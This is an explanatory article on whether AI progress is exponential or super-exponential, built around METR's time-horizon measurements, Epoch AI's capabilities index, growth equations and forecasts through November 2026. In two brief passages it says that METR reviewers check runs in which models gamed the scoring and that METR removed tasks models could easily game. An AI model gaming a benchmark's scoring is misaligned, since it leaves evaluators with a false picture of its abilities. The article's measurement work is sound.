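# Is AI Progress Exponential or Super-Exponential? The Evidence, and What It Means for Predicting AI Decision-Making

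## Exponential, super-exponential and levelling growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since 2019, but researchers disagree about the shape of the improvement. Some think it is exponential, which means growth at a constant percentage rate, like money earning compound interest. Others think it is super-exponential, which means the percentage rate itself is rising. Others expect progress to level off.

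The disagreement over which curve AI progress follows matters for predicting when, or whether, AI will make better decisions than people. A forecaster typically fits a curve to measurements of past progress and reads off the date at which it crosses some human standard. The choice of curve hardly changes the answer over a year or two, but over ten years it can move the date from quite soon to never. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that uncertainty widens so fast under exponential or faster growth that a median prediction may be of little use for making decisions.

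A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Most of the examples below use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate.

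### The equations

Let x be capability on some scale, x0 its value at the start, and t the time since then. Then dx/dt is the speed at which x is growing at time t, and k is a positive constant. Researchers usually draw the curves on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies x by the same factor (for example, 1, 10, 100, 1,000).

**Linear growth** adds the same amount every year:

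dx/dt = k, so x = x0 + k·t

On a logarithmic chart, growth by a fixed amount each period produces a curve that flattens, because each addition is a smaller percentage of the total than the last.

**Exponential growth** adds an amount in proportion to what is already there:

dx/dt = k·x, so x = x0·exp(k·t)

When growth is exponential at rate k, the doubling time is constant at 0.693/k, so a logarithmic chart shows a straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the non-profit evaluator METR, found such a line when it plotted the time horizons of frontier models against their release dates. It estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The compute used in the largest training runs has also followed this pattern, growing about fourfold a year over the past decade according to Genewein and colleagues,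 which is a doubling every six months.

**Logistic growth**, the S-curve, has a ceiling K:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x rises, the bracket shrinks. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where x is half of K and the percentage growth rate has already fallen by half. On a logarithmic chart, the line starts straight and then flattens.

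**Super-exponential growth** is a family of curves. Any curve belongs to it if its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so that the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. The best-known member is hyperbolic growth:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here e is a small positive number and has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms. The percentage growth rate is k·x^e, which rises as x rises. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, and the times therefore add up to a finite total, in the way that 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. The curve has passed every finite value by the date

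t* = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

Mathematicians call the date at which x would become infinite a singularity. If e is exactly 0, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. If e is 0.01, x0 is 1 and the first doubling takes about seven months, the singularity is about 84 years away. Few people expect growth to actually become infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions in a finite world would lower the growth rate long before that date, producing an S-curve.

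Writers on AI often treat "super-exponential" and "heading for a singularity" as the same thing, and they are not. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, double-exponential growth:

dx/dt = k·x·ln(x), so x = x0^exp(k·t)

A number that starts at 2 and is squared every year goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and has 309 digits after ten years. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet the number is finite on every date. A milder case from the same paper is a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as exp(0.05·t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but is also finite on every date.

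So an upward bend on a logarithmic chart is not a sign of a singularity. Forethought also makes the stronger point that measurements over a limited range cannot show whether a curve diverges unless one assumes the form of the equation in advance, because divergence depends on how the curve behaves all the way up.

### Three curves from one starting point

Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of one hour today. Curve A doubles every 7 months, the pace that Kwa and colleagues measured. Curve B also takes 7 months to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Curve C is logistic. It starts at the same point and grows at almost exactly the same rate at first, but levels off towards a ceiling of 100 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration.

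Curve B has a history. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, used a curve of this form with a faster first doubling of 4.5 months. They described it in words. A computational physicist writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the description into an equation. With a first doubling of 7 months, the time needed for n doublings is

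7·(1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 7/0.1, or 70 months. Curve B shows hyperbolic growth, with e of about 0.15.

After three doublings the first two curves are two months apart: A needs 21 months and B needs 19. After ten doublings they are 24 months apart, at 70 and 46. The same three curves, read off by date, give these time horizons in hours:

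| Month | C (logistic) | A (exponential) | B (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 21 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 35 | 24 | 32 | 96 |
| 49 | 56 | 128 | 2,750 |
| 63 | 84 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 70 | 91 | 1,024 | infinite |

At month 21, the three curves give values between 7.5 and 10.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues report wide error bars on each model's time horizon, and a researcher with a few measurements that noisy could not tell which curve produced them. At month 70, Curve C has nearly stopped growing, at 91 hours, Curve A has reached about six months of full-time work, and Curve B no longer has a value.

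As titotal pointed out, the date of B's singularity is just the first doubling time divided by the assumed 10%. A curve that started at a nanosecond would still reach a trillion years before month 70. (The general formula contains x0, but fixing the first doubling time also fixes the product k·x0^e, so the starting value drops out.) The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed percentage. At 5% the singularity moves to month 140, and at 20% to month 35. The original *AI 2027* model used 10% with no explanation and no allowance for uncertainty.

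The same problem arises with real data. In 2025 titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. One used the *AI 2027* form, and in its best fit each doubling took about 8% less time than the one before. The other had a squared term in its exponent, like the 10%, 20%, 30% example above. The two curves fitted the past about equally well, but when extended to 2030, the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave a time horizon of a few months.

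Levelling is just as hard to detect from early data, because a logistic curve gives little indication of its ceiling until it passes its inflection point. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and placed the inflection in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of only a few hours. But foxphilip (2026), in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. That figure is noisy, but the error would have to be enormous for the fit to hold.

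The same paper's second model is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues treat capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning training added to it, each following its own S-curve. In their account, reasoning training began to drive progress just as gains from the basic model were slowing, and the overlap made total growth look exponential. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough of similar size. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart was still rising exponentially when it ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. That was some weeks before the two curves were due to diverge. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone cannot rule out either view.

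Because the data fit several curves, people choose between them partly by argument. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that one can draw many different lines through the past measurements, but concluded that they should have given super-exponential growth of the time horizon more than the 45% weight they had assigned it. One of their reasons is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes a good deal of specialised knowledge, whereas very long tasks mostly require using the same few abilities repeatedly, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. For a system with those abilities, each further doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the last.

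That may be true of people but not of AI. The LessWrong essay *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* notes that employers use week-long trials to fill jobs that last for years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. AI systems can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. The essay still considers built-in acceleration fairly plausible but quite uncertain, which seems to be about as much as the argument can support.

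### A faster exponential is not a super-exponential

If the rate of exponential growth doubles once and then holds steady, progress follows a second, steeper exponential. On a logarithmic chart, this appears as two straight lines that meet at a kink. Under continuous acceleration, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the line keeps curving upward. People confuse the two because progress speeds up in both, and because a smooth upward curve can fit kinked data fairly well.

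A variant of Curve A shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of growth apart. It doubles every 7 months until month 21 and every 3.5 months after that. It completes its tenth doubling at month 45.5, and Curve B completes its tenth at month 45.6. An observer at that point would see that both had grown from the same start to the same level in almost the same time, and might well forecast the same future growth for both. But by month 70 the variant has reached about 131,000 hours, or some 65 years of full-time work, while Curve B has grown to infinity.

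The figure of 3.5 months is the approximate doubling time that foxphilip gives for METR's time horizon since reasoning models arrived, compared with 7 months over the longer run. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI found a similar change in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

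Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves, including a hyperbolic one, by how well each predicted data held back from the fit. On three of four measures, including the index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and were then improving two to three times as fast. This favours a one-time change in the growth rate over continuing acceleration, and it is better evidence than a good fit to old data because each curve was scored only on points it had not been fitted to.

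The cause of the faster trend is less clear than its shape. The LessWrong post *I’m confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that in a fit with one break, the faster trend starts in February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview came out, and that several models without reasoning training fall on the faster trend line.

Progress can also be exponential in some periods and super-exponential in others. Forethought describes a path on which progress is exponential while humans do the research, accelerates as AI takes over more of that work, and settles into a much faster exponential once the research cycle cannot get any shorter. Eventually it levels off at some limit. On this path the super-exponential period is real but temporary, so a forecaster who extrapolated from that period alone would wrongly predict a singularity.

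## How AI capability is measured, and how the scale shapes the curve

The equations above describe how a number x grows, but nobody can measure AI capability directly. Researchers convert test results into a number, and the choice of conversion can change the shape of the curve. Most arguments about acceleration rely on METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, or on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), measured in points. The two use nearly the same formula, but linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

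### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model has to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Converting a data file to another format by studying examples takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The current set has about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

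METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for success and speed, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) When METR has no usable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

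Next, the model attempts the same tasks, using a program that lets it run commands and read the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, describes six independent runs per task. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and if a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what human experts achieved. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

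METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the model's chance of success. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β are the ones that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.

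Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = h / 4^(1/β)

With natural logarithms and a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1. In its 2026 note, METR suggested that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but it could not rule out any increase from 0% to 50%.

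### What a two-hour horizon means

A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a human expert two hours. The two hours measure the difficulty of the tasks. The model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do.

"Half the time" is an average over tasks that differ a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

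The human expert in the definition is also a newcomer to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real maintenance work on METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so the measured length of a task depends on who is timed. The AI models' success rates fit the contractors' times better. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an experienced employee does in two hours.

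A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also probably underestimates how long the longest tasks take people, because people often failed at them and METR uses only the successful attempts, which tend to be the quick ones.

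### How Epoch AI builds its index

Timing people is expensive. Epoch AI avoids it by working out the difficulty of each benchmark from the AI models' own scores, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing people who have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind the index:

p = σ(a·(θ − b))

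Here p is a model's score on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the benchmark's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 1, a model whose ability is two units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and one whose ability is one unit below should score 27%.

Few models have taken the same set of tests, so the method depends on overlaps between the sets. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model B only a hard one, and model C both. C's two scores show roughly how much harder the second test is, so we can compare A with B. The computer does this for all the models at once, adjusting every θ, a and b until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41.

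Benchmark scores do not determine the scale's zero point or its units. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two reference points, and on its public index it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ratios on such scales are meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, so the index scores do not show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

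METR's formula is the same, except that it uses log t for difficulty and log h, the logarithm of the time horizon, for ability. (METR also gives each model its own slope, whereas Epoch AI gives one to each benchmark.) So if ability rises by the same amount every year, the time horizon is multiplied by the same factor every year.

### The same progress on different scales

Ho and colleagues checked how well the two measures agree by comparing models that had both. The best fit was

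time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

where C is ability on the paper's original scale. The formula accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. It gives 108 minutes for OpenAI's o3, where METR measured 110, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, where METR measured 137. Every extra 0.19 units of ability doubles the time horizon. If models gained 0.19 units every six months, a chart of the index would show a straight line and a chart of the time horizon in hours would show an exponential.

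Raw scores also rise in a fairly straight line. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* plots the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completed. The line steepens around 2024 but is roughly straight before and after. Each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

Relabelling the axis can straighten any curve that only goes up. One way is to replace each value of x with the date on which the curve reached it, so that the new scale rises by one year per year. Relabelling works even on the hyperbolic growth described earlier, where the percentage growth rate is k·x^e. There, −1/x^e rises at a constant rate and reaches zero, a finite value, on the date when x becomes infinite.

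A claim that AI progress is exponential, or that it is accelerating, is incomplete without a stated scale. For example, Epoch AI compared growth curves using the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so its "linear" curve is exponential in hours, and its "exponential" curve is double-exponential in hours.

### Which scales mean something without the fit

Some scales have a meaning that doesn't depend on a statistical model. Four hours of work, for example, is twice as long as two. The ECI has no such independent meaning. Epoch AI describes a value on the index as an abstract number and converts it back into expected benchmark scores to make it easier to interpret.

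The gaps between ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve in the formula. On that curve, improving from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes three times as much extra ability as improving from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the two improvements are equal. It fitted the scores just as well, so the data don't show which spacing is right. The y-axis essay points out that the general trend persists under such changes because the models stay in nearly the same order. But it also mentions an odd result from the original fit, where the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. They may have been wrong, or the data on old models may have been too thin. The index can't be used to decide between these explanations because its assumptions determine the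 size of the gaps.

Using a single scale also means assuming that every test-taker finds the same things hard. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which makes it questionable to put people and AI on the same scale. The paper tries measuring four skills separately instead.

Human hours are a better measure, but twice the hours need not mean twice the capability. METR measured time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The y-axis essay points out that if capability were proportional to hours, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The 719-minute figure is noisy, but an exponential curve will include other upgrades like it. The essay suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Research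 on how long people take to answer test questions supports this, since differences in difficulty and ability tend to multiply the time taken. If so, AI ability could be improving at a steady rate, and the exponential would come from how human working time depends on difficulty.

This is a good reason not to read a doubled time horizon as doubled intelligence. But an employer deciding which jobs to hand over to an AI cares about how long those jobs would take a person, because wages are usually paid for time. For that purpose, the exponential curve in hours is the relevant one, however the underlying ability grows.

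The odds of winning a game are another natural scale. But the best chess engines never lose to people, so their odds are effectively infinite, and few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The y-axis essay favors economic measures, such as unemployment or how much customers will pay. These matter in themselves, but they depend on many things besides capability, including how quickly companies adopt the technology.

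A scale can also bend the curve if the kind of task it measures changes partway up. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions, and most of the rest are small projects in which several actions all have to succeed. A small gain in reliability per action makes a project much more likely to succeed, so steady progress could appear to speed up as models move from single actions to projects. There is some evidence that one curve does not fit both kinds of task well. Counting Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks as successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

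The ECI may have a similar join. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the maths, coding and reasoning that reasoning models are good at. So the speed-up that both measures show in 2024 may be the same artefact in each. The essay's author calls the case far from conclusive. The ECI formula tries to adjust for how sharply each benchmark separates models, and progress could really have sped up even if the newer benchmarks are sharper. But the acceleration is less certain than the agreement between the two measures suggests. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

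### Errors per step

A simple model helps to explain why a small improvement in an AI system can add so much to its time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a version of it for AI agents. Suppose a task is a chain of n steps, each step fails with probability q, the failures are independent, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of success is

p = (1 − q)^n

Setting p to one half gives

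n = log(0.5)/log(1 − q), or about 0.69/q when q is small

With a 1% error rate per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. At 0.5% it is 138, and at 0.1% it is 693. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, even though going from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate of each step by only half a percentage point.

The horizon grows exponentially if developers reduce the error rate by the same percentage every year, and hyperbolically if they reduce it by the same amount. In the second case, the error rate would reach zero at a finite date. The model is compatible with both kinds of growth, so it is not enough on its own to determine which to expect.

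It does make a prediction that one can check. The 80% horizon should be about 0.22/q steps, or 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's measured ratio is four to six. For a system with a two-hour horizon, the model of constant errors and METR's fitted curve (with β at 1) compare as follows:

| Length of task | Success with constant errors | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 80% |
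| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 0.002% | 6% |

The two are close for short tasks but far apart for long ones, probably in part because failures are not independent. If every two-hour task were a series of random risks with a 50% chance of getting through, six runs at the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 had the same result every time on about two thirds of tasks near its horizon. This suggests that in many cases the model either had what the task required or lacked it, and luck mattered little. Success also falls more slowly with length when a group of tasks mixes easy and hard ones, because the easy ones remain doable even when they are long.

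The assumption that one failure ruins the task is also flawed, because a system that notices its mistakes can correct them. If it corrects a fraction c of its errors, the horizon becomes about 0.69/(q·(1 − c)) steps. With the error rate fixed at 1% per step, raising the share of errors corrected from 90% to 99% lengthens the horizon from 693 steps to 6,930.

Kwa and colleagues found signs of this kind of improvement in samples of failed runs. An early GPT-4 model failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later reasoning model. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made several bad edits to a file, then gave up on editing and successfully rewrote the whole file.

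A model can recover from a mistake only if it can see the mistake and undo it. Few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake as chess does, where one blunder can lose the game. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse when they had no clear feedback on whether a solution was right. Better recovery may therefore lengthen time horizons on METR's tasks more than in work where errors stay hidden or cannot be undone.

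### Must time horizons eventually grow super-exponentially?

Some forecasters think time horizons are bound to grow super-exponentially at some point, whatever the measurements show so far. Kwa and colleagues give one argument for this. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could complete every task human experts can, however long, with at least a 50% success rate would have an infinite 50% time horizon, because there would be no length beyond which it usually failed. An exponential has a finite value on every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the time horizon must have grown faster than exponentially along the way. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) calls this a good argument.

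The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that AGI arrives at a finite date. Someone who expects growth to remain exponential can accept the rest and conclude that AGI in this sense will never arrive, or will need some new development that breaks the trend. The argument is also no reason to expect AGI sooner. A forecaster who once thought a one-month time horizon would be enough for AGI, and now accepts that it has to be infinite, should if anything expect AGI later.

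It is also doubtful that matching human experts requires an infinite time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long it took the people who completed it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, after other mathematicians had failed for centuries. By METR's rule, the proof is a seven-year task, although hardly any mathematician could have completed it in that time. An AI system that succeeded at half of all such tasks would be far better than human experts but would still have a finite time horizon.

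People have finite time horizons too. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors and got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours. They consider this too low, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. Still, they would have expected only about eight hours, the most that the contractors were paid to spend on a task.

Under a different definition, the time horizon can become infinite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human contractors. Defined this way, it doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's version over the same period. It becomes infinite once the AI is more reliable than people at every task length, which could happen through quite gradual improvement. The chess engines' odds against human players changed in much the same way. An infinite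 value would mean that people are no longer a useful yardstick, and it would not imply a sudden change in the AI.

If AI comes to match experts on tasks of every length by some finite date, then a time horizon defined by that standard must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. This doesn't determine when the faster growth would start or how sharp the change would be. Growth could remain exponential until shortly before AGI and then jump, or it could become super-exponential years earlier.

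A second argument gives a reason to expect the curve to start bending early. *AI 2027* argues that going from one-year to two-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because very long tasks mostly reuse the same abilities.

Some invented numbers show how this would produce super-exponential growth. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 100 new skills and each later doubling takes 10% fewer. Infinitely many doublings then take only 1,000 skills in total. If AI systems gain skills at a constant rate and the first 100 take seven months, they will have all 1,000 by month 70, and the time horizon will be infinite. This is Curve B from the previous section.

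The assumption that skills are acquired at a constant rate is weak. Skills that matter only in very long tasks are probably harder to teach, because few detailed records of year-long projects exist to learn from, and a year-long attempt takes far longer to run and judge than a ten-minute one. If each doubling in task length needs 10% fewer new skills than the last, but each skill takes 11% longer to acquire, the effects cancel and growth is exponential again.

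The number of new skills may not shrink either. METR points out that most of the months-long tasks people do require collaboration, while the tasks in its main set are self-contained. A two-hour exercise rarely involves working with colleagues or adapting when a client changes the goal. METR adds that it is unclear whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person, so we cannot tell from its data which is right.

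The argument from skills can in principle be tested on a single model. If long tasks need few extra skills, the model's success rate should fall more and more slowly as tasks lengthen. METR's curve falls more slowly than a constant error rate would predict, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect. The measurements also become unreliable for tasks of 16 hours, and the argument is mainly about tasks that take months or years.

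The trend over time does not yet show whether progress is exponential or super-exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results, and all four matched the past equally well. Projected forward, the exponential curve reaches a time horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, and an accelerating curve reaches it between July 2028 and March 2032 (both 95% ranges).

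The size of the effect is therefore close to a guess, but it can move a forecast by more than a decade. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives an example from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. With the model's default setting, in which each doubling is 8% easier than the last, the forecast for superintelligence is July 2034. If each doubling is equally hard, the forecast moves to after 2045.

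## What the measurements from 2019 to late 2026 show

In March 2023, GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about three and a half minutes on METR's software tasks. By November 2026, the best public models had reached about a working week. That is roughly nine doublings in 44 months, or one every five months. METR first measured one every seven months, so growth has sped up, but it is much less clear whether it sped up once, around 2024, or has been speeding up ever since.

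### METR's results, March 2025 to November 2026

The first chart, in March 2025, covered models released since early 2019. METR reports on its results page that an exponential fitted these models much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing. The result against the hyperbola is weaker than it sounds, because reasoning models had been out for only six months and the data therefore contained very little of the period in which people later saw an acceleration.

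Kwa and colleagues argued that their forecast would hold even if the time horizons were off by a factor of ten. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so if every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would reach any given task length about 23 months later. Even with that delay, they predicted that in under a decade AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

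By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily game the task. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

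METR then re-measured 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the doubling times on the old and new tasks, with 95% intervals where METR published them, and the yearly growth each implies. The last row gives the November 2026 figure.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (170) | since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 3.6× |
| New (228), with old results for three early models | since 2019 | 196 | 3.6× |
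| Old | since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 4.6× |
| New | since 2023 | 131 (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Old | since 2024 | 109 | 10× |
| New | since 2024 | 89 | 17× |
| November 2026 suite | not comparable | about 110 | 10× |

The case for a speed-up became much stronger because METR changed its tasks. On the old tasks, the interval for growth since 2023 overlaps most of the interval for the whole period, so a sceptic could have attributed the difference to noise. On the new tasks, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the start of the old whole-period interval.

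The larger task set was soon too easy to measure the newest models precisely. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, which made the trend slightly less steep. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was then about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and did not take the central estimate literally.

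In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations in April. METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released four and a half months before Mythos Preview, had a horizon of 293 minutes. Doubling every 196 days from there gives 8 hours, every 131 days gives 10, and every 89 days gives 14. The interval just excludes the slowest pace but is too wide to distinguish between the other two.

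It is also compatible with much faster progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two. Since that index tracks METR's results fairly closely, Todd expected the model to have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's set, and an 80% horizon of around six hours. Todd thought the most likely explanation for the jump was a fluke or an unusually large training run, and added that one noisy measurement barely changes the best estimate of a trend. Opus 4.6 had raised similar hopes two months earlier. Its 50% horizon was slightly above the trend line, but its 80% horizon was on the line or slightly below.

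In June, METR ran Mythos 5, the next model in the series, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and that METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. The results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend, but presumably also with a larger one, because a test that is almost too easy for a model cannot measure how far the model's ability extends beyond it.

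On November 20, METR published results from a harder task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing The Information: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

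This was a fair test of the older trend because Cotra had published a forecast in January. The long-run doubling time implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend, giving a median forecast of 24 hours and only a 20% chance of anything above about 40. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, a working week, weeks before the end of the year. The two suites are different, but their measurements would have to disagree by a factor of two for the result to fit a seven-month doubling time.

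The faster of the January estimates was not especially accurate either. Starting from Opus 4.5's 293 minutes, the horizon would reach about 33 hours after a year if it doubled every 131 days, and about 80 hours if it doubled every 89 days. GPT-6 Astra had been out for some weeks by then, so the actual pace was probably between these two rates.

### What moves the doubling time

The measured doubling time depends partly on the tasks. On METR's old tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, which is 5.7 doublings in 32 months, or one every 5.6 months. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. METR thinks that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore have a slightly different trend. GPT-5's horizon changed more than that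 of GPT-4 or Opus 4.5, rising from 138 minutes to 214.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a smaller and less consistent effect. On the same tasks, the switch lowered o3's time horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

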